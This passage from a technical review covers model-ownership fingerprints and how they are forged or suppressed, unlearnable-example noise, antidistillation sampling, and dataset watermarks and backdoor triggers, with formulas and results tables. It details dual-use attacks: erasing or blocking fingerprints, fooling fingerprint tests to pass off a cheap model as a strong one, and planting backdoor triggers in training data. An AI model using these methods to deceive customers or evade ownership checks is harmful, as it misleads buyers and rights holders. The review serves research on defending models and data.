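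Choosing the labels first doesn't solve the problem. In another CIFAR-10 test, the ownership method set the wrong labels in advance, so the accuser could alter only the images. The innocent model still matched 69.3% of the labels. An accuser whose own model had 75% accuracy could claim a model with 86% accuracy when the judge set the threshold halfway between the scores of unrelated models and real copies. Computing the false triggers took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the helper models. However, the accuser needed data similar to the competitor's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim.

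Similar attacks work against fingerprints that nobody planted. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrated false claims against three methods that compare models on test samples. *SELF* (2025) attacked a method that compares the internals of language models. A dishonest owner of Llama2-7B could make the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look like a copy by choosing the input carefully, without changing either model.

A seller can also use a false fingerprint to deceive customers. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes GhostPrint, an attack that helps a seller charge for a strong model while running a cheap one. The seller trains the cheap model on the strong model's answers to questions that are likely to appear in fingerprint tests. A customer who runs such a test may then wrongly conclude that she is getting the strong model.

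### Remedies for false claims and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for a trusted judge to generate the triggers. If the judge draws random images and labels, the accuser can't look for images that already fool everyone's models, and the chance calculation is valid again. But with a planted mark, every developer has to involve the judge before releasing a model, even if no dispute ever arises. Fingerprints taken from a finished model take less work because the judge can generate them when a dispute starts. *iSeal* (2025) applies this idea to language models by having the judge assign both the test questions and the expected answers.

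The judge could instead check triggers that the accuser made. Liu and colleagues suggest training several unrelated models and rejecting any claim that would make those models look stolen too. The judge has to pay for the training, and an accuser who files many claims could learn from the decisions how to fool the judge's models, so the judge would need to limit the number of claims or charge for them. A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the rules wouldn't help with planted marks, because she could choose dishonest images before the proof begins. For fingerprints taken from a finished model, the proof would have to cover the model's entire training, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

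Both developers also need to publish dated commitments before release. Without them, an accuser can wait for a competitor's model to appear and build triggers that fool only that model. These triggers would not fool the judge's unrelated models, so the check would miss the fraud. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a commitment. Dating a commitment also requires a trusted service or a public ledger.

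An honest developer can partly protect herself by training her model to resist perturbations. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false match from 94.3% to 32.5%, but that was still above the halfway threshold of 29%, so the accuser would have won. The model's accuracy also fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and this kind of training takes 3 to 30 times longer.

### Suppressing the fingerprints of language models

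A dishonest operator has the simpler aim of keeping the stolen model from giving the secret reply. The fine-tuning tests in the previous section didn't cover this. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods against an operator who has the model's parameters and knows the method but not the secrets. It assumed the operator had no other model of equal quality.

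Suppose the secret reply is "hedgehog". The model has memorised it, so it is probably the most likely first word, and the operator can block whichever word is most likely. The model may then write "The answer is hedgehog", which still reveals the secret. A stronger attack generates several possible replies, finds the unusual word that keeps appearing, and blocks it. Blocking likely words in every reply would also spoil correct answers to ordinary questions, so the operator blocks a word only when the model gives it a suspiciously high probability, as it tends to do with memorised text.

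The team also tested the kind of filter that could block TRAP. It used a small language model to measure how improbable each question was, and this separated one method's triggers almost perfectly from real users' questions.

In the team's summary, eight of the ten methods failed completely, and a ninth failed on 94% of its fingerprints. One of the eight was the method with unusual but sensible replies, which three of the same researchers had helped invent. It failed on every trigger, and the attack lowered the model's average score on four standard tests by less than 5%.

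Some of these figures depend on how strictly the protector checks the answers. If she accepted the secret word anywhere in the reply, suppression fell to about 95% for a method called Chain-and-Hash and about 90% for another. Chain-and-Hash used 128 triggers, so about six would still work. An unrelated model would rarely answer an uncommon question with a particular randomly chosen word, so six matches could still be good evidence.

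The method that resisted the attack best plants a *watermark*, a statistical preference for certain words, in the model's answers on one subject, such as health. The preference leaked into other subjects, so the team could estimate it and push the model the other way. This hid the watermark in 65% of answers, while the model kept 92% of its test score. The detection test would still flag about 35% of answers, compared with the 1% it should flag from an unmarked model, so a protector who can ask enough questions would still have a strong case.

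The paper that introduced the watermark, *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), reported better results. In its tests on three models, the mark survived every attack, including rewording of the answers. The results may differ because Nasery and colleagues tried to learn the watermark itself, which requires more access and effort than rewording.

Operators can also remove planted fingerprints permanently. *MEraser* (2025) describes a method that trains the model on 300 mismatched examples to erase the fingerprint, then on 600 clean ones to restore its normal ability. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this removed 90% to 100% of the fingerprints planted by three methods. Each method needed different training settings, so an operator who didn't know which one the protector had used might have trouble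 finding the right settings. The same study presented two attacks that suppressed 90% to 100% of the fingerprints without changing the model, while ordinary fine-tuning removed none.

### Which failures come with planting a flaw

Better protocols can prevent most false claims, although someone has to pay for the judge. They can also fix some of the weaknesses that make suppression easy. Nasery and colleagues recommend triggers that look like normal questions, checks that don't require an exact reply, and fingerprints that reveal nothing about one another. Looser checks make chance matches more likely, so the protector may need more triggers.

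The model's suspicious confidence in the secret reply is much harder to fix. A protector could train the reply less strongly so that it stands out less, but ordinary fine-tuning is then more likely to erase it. Similarly, a weaker trapdoor attracts fewer attacks. The strength that makes either flaw useful also helps the opponent find it, so better secrecy can't fully solve the problem, at least for flaws that work by memorisation or attraction. The watermark results suggest that spreading a weak signal over many answers is a better approach.

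Model owners can also plant nothing and look for similarities that copying leaves behind. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested such a fingerprint against an opponent who knew the whole method but not the owner's private test inputs. The opponent fine-tuned the copy to look different on inputs they chose, but it still looked like a copy on the owner's inputs throughout the attack. Stronger attempts to disguise the copy damaged it more.

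Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, need only a suspect model's answers. They measure the probability the original model assigns to those answers and compare this with several unrelated models. They tested copies altered by new system prompts, extra training, merged parameters or other changes, but none disguised to defeat the test. When the threshold allowed false accusations against 3% of unrelated models, the method recognised between 54% and 100% of the copies, depending on the original model. Like IPGuard, it is therefore better suited to deciding whether to investigate than to settling a dispute.

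## Can images or text be made useless for training?

People who publish photographs or datasets may prefer to make their material useless for unauthorized training, rather than rely on an ownership test after somebody has copied a model. Researchers call such material *unlearnable examples*. Each picture looks normal to a person, but a classifier trained on thousands of them does little better than guessing on new pictures. Unlike Nightshade, which tries to teach a model something false, unlearnable examples are supposed to prevent it from learning anything from them.

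Protection that is fixed when pictures are released is hard to make effective, because the trainer can still choose how to process the pictures, which model to start from and how to train it.

### Noise that makes training too easy

Most adversarial perturbations raise a model's loss. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, computed noise that lowers it, which they called *error-minimising noise*. A model learns by reducing its loss, so if the loss is already close to zero, it has almost nothing left to learn. They solved

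min over θ of E[ min over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

Here f is a surrogate model with parameters θ, x is a training picture, y is its label, and δ is the noise. E means the average over all the training pictures. The budget ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness. The model and the noise both work to reduce the same loss, so the program alternates between them:

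1. It trains the surrogate for a few steps on the pictures with their current noise.
2. It holds the surrogate still and adjusts the noise to reduce the loss further, keeping every change within the budget.
3. It repeats both steps until the surrogate labels nearly all the noisy pictures correctly.

The protector can compute separate noise for every picture or use one pattern for each class. A shared pattern is easier for a model to learn, but also easier for an opponent to find by averaging the pictures in a class.

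In the original tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean new pictures fell from about 95% to between 16% and 20%. Guessing would give 10%.

### Why a model learns the noise instead of the picture

Suppose a dataset contains only cats and dogs. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The protector generates one random pattern of 3,072 plus and minus signs and uses it for every picture. In cat pictures, she raises each value with a plus sign by 8/255 and lowers each value with a minus sign by the same amount. In dog pictures, she does the reverse.

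A model can tell the classes apart by multiplying each value by its random sign and adding up the results. The noise contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about +96 for a cat and −96 for a dog. The picture itself contributes much less, because its values are unrelated to the random signs and mostly cancel out. If they typically differ from the average picture by 0.25, they contribute about √3,072 × 0.25, or 14 in either direction. The rule "positive means cat" therefore works on almost every training picture. On a new picture without the noise, only the picture's own random contribution remains, so the rule does no better than chance.

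A model needs many layers and a lot of training to recognise a cat by its ears and muzzle. It learns the sum first, and further training then changes it little, because the correction from each picture is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the correction becomes 50 times smaller.

Several experiments support this *shortcut* explanation. One later method uses no surrogate model and adds patterns that a straight-line rule can separate, like the signs above. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.5%. A method that changes a single pixel in each picture reduced accuracy to 15.6%. However, some noise that works equally well can't be separated by a straight-line rule, so the shortcut only has to be easy for a neural network to learn.

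Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, started from the opposite objective. They took a model that had finished training and computed perturbations that *raised* its loss:

max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ*), y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε,

where θ* stands for the finished model's parameters, which don't change. They published the perturbed pictures with their correct labels. If the perturbation gives a dog picture the faint features of a cat, a new model learns that those features mean "dog", and it may then call real cats dogs. So an error-maximising poison can teach a false rule, while error-minimising noise makes the true rule unnecessary. The two may still have a lot in common, because a straight-line rule can separate both kinds of noise by class.

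### Processing, adversarial training and augmentation

A trainer who knows about the noise can try to damage it before or during training. The table shows Cai and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 for error-minimising noise and for FUSE, a method they designed to survive filtering. The figures are percentages of clean test pictures that the trained model labelled correctly.

| What the trainer does | No protection | Error-minimising noise | FUSE |
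|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Removes fine detail (low-pass filter) | 90.4 | 23.6 | 10.1 |
| Low-pass filter and very heavy JPEG compression | 82.2 | 81.9 | 54.6 |
| Adversarial training | 85.0 | 84.8 | 10.8 |
| Purifies the pictures with D-VAE | 93.3 | 91.4 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tunes part of CLIP | 90.5 | 90.2 | 86.2 |

Most unlearnable noise is in the fine detail of a picture, which filters and compression remove first. The low-pass filter alone did little against error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, but it raised accuracy to more than 50% for two other methods. While computing the noise, FUSE removes a random band of detail at every step, anywhere from the broadest shapes to the finest textures, so that what remains has to work on its own. Without this step, accuracy after filtering was 57% instead of 10%.

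*Adversarial training* means computing a fresh perturbation for each picture at every step and training the model on the result. The trainer's perturbation can hide or reverse the protector's noise, so the shortcut stops being reliable. Huang and colleagues had already found that it raised accuracy on their data to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded by including the trainer's perturbation, ρ, in the objective:

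min over θ, min over δ, max over ρ of ℓ(f(x + δ + ρ; θ), y).

The noise now has to keep the loss low even after the trainer has added the perturbations that raise it most. This works only up to the ρ that the protector planned for. A trainer can choose a larger one, though her model will be less accurate. Even at the strength in the table, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unprotected pictures by almost ten percentage points.

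D-VAE, a more precise tool, is a generative model that learns to separate the noise from the picture. It almost completely undid the effect of error-minimising noise but failed against FUSE. FUSE's resistance is impressive, but nobody designed D-VAE to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that researchers test visual protections mostly against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

Another approach is *augmentation*, or training on edited copies of each picture. Dang, Sura and Xiong (October 2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, described a way to search for the edits that most damage the shortcut. They first train a model on protected pictures until it depends on the noise. If an edit sharply raises this model's loss, it has probably broken the shortcut. Their program uses gradients to search combinations of up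 to 18 common edits, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, with a penalty for edits that spoil the picture.

With the edits alone, accuracy stayed near 25% under ordinary training. The team then used a training schedule from UEraser, a 2023 countermeasure. For the first 50 of 200 passes through the data, the program makes several altered copies of each picture and trains on the copy on which the model's error is largest. This raised accuracy on error-minimising noise to 80.0%.

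UEraser itself did better with only three kinds of edit, reaching 83.9% on the same data and between 88% and 90% on five other protections, compared with 91.9% on unprotected pictures. Dang and colleagues report that it needs 200 training passes instead of 30 for this kind of model, but that is still little compute for a small classifier. The newer search also transferred poorly, and edits learned on error-minimising noise recovered only 22.1% on one other protection. Dang and colleagues argue that a protector who hardened her noise against some edits would only push the search towards others, but they left testing this to future work. All six protections in their study date from 2023 or earlier, so it is still unknown how well FUSE would resist either method.

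### Starting from a pretrained model

Trainers now usually fine-tune a *pretrained* model, one that has already learned from a large general collection of pictures, rather than start with random parameters. Such a model already responds to edges, textures and shapes, so the content of a picture is no longer much harder to learn than the noise.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.1% without protection, 61.8% with error-minimising noise, and between 54% and 83% with four other protections. To test whether pretraining had weakened the protection, the team replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. The protection grew stronger with each replacement.

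Their remedy, BAIT, trains the noise to win when it disagrees with the picture:

min over δ of E[ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δⱼ; θ), yⱼ) ], where θ minimises E[ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ].

Here i is the picture's true class, j is a different class, and each class has its own noise pattern. If i is "dog" and j is "cat", the condition on the right represents a trainer fitting the model to dog pictures with dog noise and the label "dog". The objective on the left then puts cat noise on a dog picture and adjusts the noise until the model classifies the picture as "cat". The program begins with the wrong class to which the model gives the highest probability and ends with the one to which it gives the lowest, such as "truck" for a dog, so that the noise can determine the classification without relying on the picture's own features.

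With BAIT, accuracy fell to 14.4%, and it stayed at or below 21% when the trainer's model had learned from other collections. Heavy compression is again the exception. At the lowest JPEG quality the team tried, accuracy with BAIT rose to 68.1%, compared with 74.0% for unprotected pictures at the same quality. Li and colleagues give this result little weight because the compressed pictures look bad, but a trainer doesn't need attractive pictures. More than half of the accuracy she lost was due to the compression rather than BAIT.

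A trainer can also *freeze* the early layers of a pretrained model, so that training on the protected pictures can't change them. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that freezing the first two blocks of layers raised accuracy on one protected dataset from 13.9% to 79.3%. On clean pictures, freezing lowered accuracy by only about three points. They think the frozen layers filter out the noise and pass on the natural features learned in pretraining. Noise computed for one particular set of pretrained parameters held up better against freezing, but worked poorly with other sets, and a protector can't know which set the trainer will use. Wang and colleagues propose noise that resembles natural features in the early layers, and report that it still works when those layers are frozen.

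A trainer without a pretrained model can make one from the protected pictures using *contrastive learning*, which teaches a model to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. This training uses no labels, so noise that predicts the label is a much weaker shortcut. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that models trained this way on data with error-minimising noise still reach high accuracy.

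The CLIP results, in the last row of the table above, are the most worrying for protectors. CLIP could already label 79.2% of the test pictures before it had trained on any of the dataset. Fine-tuning on unprotected pictures added 11.3 percentage points, and fine-tuning on pictures with FUSE added 7.0. So FUSE, the best protection in the study, removed only about 40% of the benefit, even though Cai and colleagues fine-tuned just a small part of the model. Unlearnable noise does little for pictures of things the model can already recognise, such as cats. It would be more useful for things that weren't in the model's training data, such as a private person's face.

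### When only some of the pictures have noise

Most tests assume that every training picture carries protective noise. That is realistic for a company that releases its own dataset, but not for a photographer whose pictures end up in a huge scraped collection. Adding a few clean pictures is enough to make the model work again, but this doesn't show that it learned much from the protected ones. Testing that requires comparing a model trained on the mixture with one trained on the clean pictures alone, as Li and colleagues did with their pretrained classifier.

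| Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 clean | 67.6% |
| 5,000 clean and 45,000 with BAIT | 71.9% |
| 5,000 clean and 45,000 with error-minimising noise | 77.3% |
| 10,000 clean | 73.9% |
| 50,000 clean | 84.1% |

By interpolation between the measured points, the 45,000 pictures with BAIT helped the model roughly as much as 3,400 extra clean ones would have, or about 13 protected pictures to one clean one. For error-minimising noise, the ratio was only about 4 to 1. BAIT therefore removed most of the protected pictures' value for training, but it didn't damage the model, so it can't deter scraping by threatening damage, which is what Nightshade's makers hope to do. It may still satisfy someone who only wants her own pictures to contribute as little as possible. Both ratios assume that the trainer does nothing to counter the noise.

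### What "provably unlearnable" means

New protections tend to fail against later countermeasures, so researchers have looked for a guarantee. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, gives an upper limit on the accuracy that certain classifiers can reach. This limit is called the *(q, η)-learnability* of the protected data.

The protector trains a surrogate on her protected pictures and obtains parameters θ. She then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the parameters many times, and measures the accuracy of each altered classifier on clean pictures. Suppose that she wants a statement about every classifier within a distance η of θ. If a trainer's parameters differ from hers by at most η, the two clouds of randomly altered classifiers overlap, so what she measures in her own cloud limits what can happen in the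 trainer's. The limit is the accuracy at the following percentile of her measurements:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At least a share q of the altered versions of any classifier within the distance then score no higher than this limit.

For q = 0.9 and η = 0, she reads off the 90th percentile. When η equals σ, she needs roughly the 99th percentile, and when it is twice σ, the 99.95th. As η grows, the limit becomes looser and she needs many more measurements to estimate it. Increasing σ allows a greater distance, but it also loosens the limit because her cloud then includes more varied classifiers, some of which may be accurate. The paper's test on text used SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With q = 0.9, the limit was 52% at distance 0 and 61% at distance 1, compared with about 50% for guessing.

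A distance of 1 is small. In a network with a million parameters, changing each one by 0.001 is enough to reach it. A trainer who starts from different random values or a pretrained model, filters the pictures, or adds clean data will normally end up much further away. The distance isn't defined for a network with a different design. The certificate therefore holds for classifiers close to the protector's surrogate, but doesn't limit what a determined trainer can achieve.

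In Cai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, noise made with the certified method held an ordinary classifier to 2.6% accuracy. Low-pass filtering the pictures before training raised accuracy to 56.2%, compared with 63.2% for filtered pictures that had never had noise. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the filter led training to parameters that the certificate doesn't cover. One practical advantage of the certified method is that the protector can give permitted users her noise patterns so they can restore the data.

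### Making a model's answers worse to learn from

Writers can't add invisible noise to a sentence, but a language model usually has several acceptable next words, and its owner can favour those that are bad for anyone who trains on the output. This is aimed at opponents who want to *distil* the model, which means training a cheaper one, the student, to imitate its answers. The most valuable material for them is the *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer.

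Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the original model, the teacher, picks each word. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which may be parts of words.) They don't know which student the opponent will train, so they use a surrogate, the proxy. They compute the gradient g of the proxy's loss on a set of maths problems, and make a second copy of the proxy whose parameters move a small distance h along g. This copy is slightly worse at maths. Each possible next word v then gets a score

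D(v) = [ log p(v; proxy + h·g) − log p(v; proxy) ] / h,

and the teacher chooses v with a probability proportional to

exp( log p(v; teacher)/τ + λ·D(v) ).

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the protection. D(v) is positive when the worse copy gives the word a higher probability than the ordinary proxy does. Training on such a word shifts a student's parameters in a direction that makes it worse at maths, at least if the student resembles the proxy.

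For example, suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "thus" 40%, and τ is 1. If λ·D is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus", the weights become 0.6 for "so" and 0.4 × e^0.5, or about 0.66, for "thus", which is now slightly more likely. Either word suits the reader, but over thousands of words, small shifts like this could make the text poor training data for the student.

The method runs the proxy twice for every word. The team's teacher had seven billion parameters and the proxy three billion, so this nearly doubled the computation, though the increase would be small with a much larger teacher. The teacher's loss of quality is a bigger problem. To make a student less accurate than it was before distillation, the team had to let the teacher's accuracy on a set of school maths problems fall to 70%. When the team simply made the teacher's choices more random, the teacher's accuracy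 had to fall to 20% to harm the student as much.

The sample traces show what honest users would see. With the teacher at 82%, the working was readable apart from a few odd words, such as "Stingy" before a girl's name. At about 71%, one trace repeated "fiber" and then included an apology for being unable to help with painting charges, though the final answer was correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method could also make a model switch languages mid-reasoning. Its alternative is to train a small add-on for the teacher, which avoids running a proxy for each word and aims to keep the reasoning fluent.

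*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) instead rewrites the finished trace. It targets the model's remarks to itself, which tell a reader little but seem to matter to a student model. The researchers report that the rewritten traces kept their information and still weakened student models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) adds that the changes should be hard to detect, since a copier who recognises altered traces can throw them away.

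### Further training after distillation

All these tests measured the student right after distillation. A company that wants a strong model would probably continue with *reinforcement learning*, in which the student tries many solutions to problems with known answers and training makes the correct ones more likely.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the antidistillation test with this extra stage. They tested the defense at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, students from the two milder settings were almost as good as one that had learned from unaltered traces, and better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the strongest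 setting, which left the teacher so inaccurate that it was hardly worth copying. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of solutions a student model can find, even if it often picks a wrong one, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to pick the right ones. Altered traces seem to harm the student's choices more than its range, and reinforcement learning repairs those choices. The evidence comes from maths problems and a student with only half a billion parameters, so it may not apply to larger models or to tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

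Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already show customers a summary of the reasoning and hide the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues also tested this protection, using a small, freely available model to expand the summaries into plausible traces. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on these did about as well as those trained on full traces. A company could publish less, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as someone trying to copy the model.

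Model owners have a strong motive to make their models' outputs useless for training. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Companies that react this quickly would probably also adapt to a known protection.

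The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked in March 2026 and showed that Anthropic had built a poisoning tool of its own. The blogger alex000kim (2026) found a setting that makes Anthropic's server add definitions of fake tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who records the traffic to train a rival model would also record the fake tools. The security company Trend Micro described the same mechanism. Anthropic could switch the setting on or off remotely, so the code doesn't show how often it was used, and there is no public measurement of its effect on a copied model. The fake tools should bother honest users less than garbled reasoning does, but a copier who knows about them can look for tools that the assistant never uses and delete them.

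### The experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would give the trainer every advantage she has in practice. The protector would publish a dataset of things that no existing model has been trained on, such as newly photographed faces or objects, because CLIP's pretraining on cats and trucks makes results on those hard to interpret. She would also publish the program that adds the noise and keep only her random choices secret. Several independent teams would then have a few months to train the best classifier they could. They could start from any pretrained model, run the program on their own pictures to study the noise, and buy clean pictures at a fixed price.

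The organisers would record how many clean pictures, how much computing and how many hours of skilled work each team needed to come within one percentage point of a model trained on the unprotected originals. They should also report how many protected pictures were worth one clean picture after the teams had adapted. If BAIT's ratio of 13 to 1 fell to 2 to 1 after a week's work, the protection would be little more than a nuisance. If it stayed near 13 to 1, most trainers would do better to buy a licence or photograph the objects themselves.

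The same test would work for text if it allowed reinforcement learning and measured the extra training and extra questions to the teacher that were needed. But the organisers would first have to limit the harm to honest users, perhaps to a loss of one point in the teacher's accuracy and no difference that readers could see in a blind comparison. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, the teacher lost 10% of its accuracy even at the mildest setting, which gave almost no lasting protection.

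## Can a hidden mark prove that data was used?

A mark that serves only as evidence is easier to make work than unlearnable noise, which fails as soon as a trainer finds one way to learn from the pictures. The trainer's model may learn everything in the data, as long as training also leaves a trace that an unrelated model would rarely show by chance. Researchers express this as a *p-value*, the probability that a model that never saw the data would show a trace at least as strong. Calculating a valid p-value is often harder than leaving the trace, because the protector has to know how unrelated models behave.

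### A secret direction in a single picture

The simplest case involves no training. A photographer wants to recognise her own picture after somebody has cropped and reposted it. Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, hid a mark in the picture's features. The protector draws a random direction a, a list of 2,048 numbers scaled to length 1, and keeps it secret. Starting from the original picture x₀, she then solves

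min over x of E[ λ · L(φ(t(x))) + d(x, x₀) ], with L(z) = ‖z‖² cos²θ − (z · a)².

Here φ is a feature extractor, t is a random edit such as a rotation or crop, and E is the average over such edits. L falls as the features z line up with the secret direction, d measures how much the picture has changed, and λ sets the balance between them. The program applies a different edit at each step, so the mark has to work on edited copies too.

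To check a picture, the protector computes the score

s = |z · a| / ‖z‖,

and counts the picture as marked if s is above cos θ. The score is 0 if the features are perpendicular to the secret direction and 1 if they are parallel to it. For an unmarked picture with d features, the probability of passing is

P(s > cos θ) = 1 − I(cos²θ; 1/2, (d − 1)/2),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which statistical software can compute. With 2,048 features, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and an unmarked picture typically scores about 0.02. A threshold of about 0.11 therefore gives only one false match in a million. At that setting, the detector flagged one of ImageNet's 1,281,167 unmarked pictures, about as many as the formula predicts.

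On 1,000 photographs with almost invisible marks, the detector recognised 97% after a 25-degree rotation, 81% after fairly strong JPEG compression and 39% after nine tenths of the picture was cropped away. These are ordinary edits, but general image models can erase many marks of this kind.

### Radioactive data

A watermark in a picture normally leaves no trace in a classifier, because training ignores anything that doesn't help to predict the label. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, gave every class its own secret direction, so that the mark does help. The method has four steps:

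1. The protector draws a random direction u for each class and perturbs some of that class's pictures so that their features move towards u. The labels stay correct.
2. The opponent trains a classifier on a dataset that includes these pictures. Its last layer has a list of weights w for each class, which training builds up largely from the features of that class's pictures. The weights therefore pick up a little of u.
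3. The opponent's network arranges its features differently from the protector's. She runs unmarked pictures through both networks and fits a matrix that translates one set of features into the other.
4. She computes the cosine between u and the translated weights for each class.

For the first step, she solves

min over δ of −(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)) · u + λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

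The first term rewards movement towards u, and the other two keep the picture and its features close to the originals.

If the opponent never used the marked pictures, u is just a random direction, so each cosine follows the same kind of distribution as the score for a single picture. This gives a p-value pᵢ for each of the k classes. She combines them with Fisher's method:

Z = −2 · Σ ln pᵢ,

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if the model is innocent. Combining the classes makes the test very sensitive. A p-value of 0.3 means nothing for one class, but if all 1,000 ImageNet classes gave 0.3, the combined p-value would be below one in a billion.

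The table shows p-values for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. The team computed all the marks on a ResNet-18.

| Opponent's network | 1% marked | 2% marked | 5% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, central crops only | 0.22 | 0.02 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| VGG-16 | 0.007 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹³² |

Training on random crops, which is the usual practice, made the mark easier to detect. When 1% of the pictures were marked, the test on a ResNet-18 trained with random crops gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴, while training with central crops gave no useful evidence. Marking 1% changed the model's accuracy by no more than the ordinary variation between training runs.

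One percent of ImageNet is still about 12,800 pictures, so the method suits the owner of a large collection better than a single photographer. On photographs of places, with marks computed by a network trained on ImageNet, the method required marking 10% of the pictures to get a p-value below 0.001.

The main test also requires the suspect model's parameters. With queries alone, the protector can check whether the model's loss is lower on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when at least 20% of the data was marked. If the service returns full probabilities, she can instead distil the suspect model into a copy and inspect that, which gave a p-value of about 0.0009 when 2% of the data was marked.

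Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that the opponent trains normally and doesn't look for marks. They thought analyzing the features would probably reveal the secret directions, and called the method a proof of concept.

### Dataset backdoors and the harm they do

A backdoor leaves a trace that the protector can test by querying a service. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the owner puts a trigger, such as a small cross, on 10% of the pictures and relabels them as one target class. Later she takes 100 ordinary pictures from other classes and sends each to the suspect model twice, with and without the trigger. If D is the increase in the probability of the target class, she computes

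t = (D̄ − 0.2) / (sd(D)/√100),

where D̄ is the average increase and sd(D) its standard deviation. A large t means the trigger raises the probability by clearly more than 0.2.

On CIFAR-10, the p-values were between 10⁻⁵⁶ and 10⁻¹⁶³ for models trained on the marked data, and about 1 for unrelated models. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. When the service returned only its top label, the evidence was much weaker, with p-values of up to 0.018 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

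The tiny p-values are misleading. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) points out that nobody has proved that the probabilities of a model not trained on the marked data change by less than the chosen threshold when a trigger appears. Suppose such a model calls every picture with a cross on it a frog. If the owner used a cross as her trigger and drew her target label at random from ten, she would have a one in ten chance of picking "frog". Testing more pictures would make the p-value smaller, but the chance of this coincidence would still be one in ten.

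A dataset backdoor also affects honest users. If a university trains a model on the data with permission, anybody who knows the trigger can fool that model. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, tried to reduce the danger by making the trigger cause unpredictable mistakes, so that an attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. *HoneyImage* (2025) criticises backdoor marks for relying on misclassification at all. *X-Mark* (2026), a mark for medical image datasets, still identifies a model by its mistakes on marked scans. That seems a poor choice for medicine, where a mistake on a real scan could hurt a patient.

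In *Domain Watermark* (2023), Guo, Li and colleagues reversed the test by using marked data to teach a model to get something right. They first trained a program to restyle pictures so that a person still sees the same object but ordinary models fail to recognise it. They then added faint perturbations to 10% of the dataset, keeping the labels correct, so that a model trained on it would learn to recognise the restyled pictures.

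On CIFAR-10, a model trained on the marked data classified 90% of the restyled pictures correctly, compared with 13% for an unrelated model. With an ordinary backdoor, a marked model misclassified every test picture, and with the two untargeted versions it misclassified 85% and 89%. The new mark was weaker on a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the marked model classified 58% correctly and an unrelated one 6%. The test gave p-values of 10⁻⁵⁴ and 10⁻⁶, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. As with frontier stitching, the expected answers are the correct ones, so a future model that is better at classifying unusual styles might be wrongly identified as trained on the marked data.

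### Why membership tests can't bound false accusations

Most people who suspect that a company trained a model on their work never marked that work. They may turn to *membership inference*, which began as an attack on privacy. An attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is unusually low.
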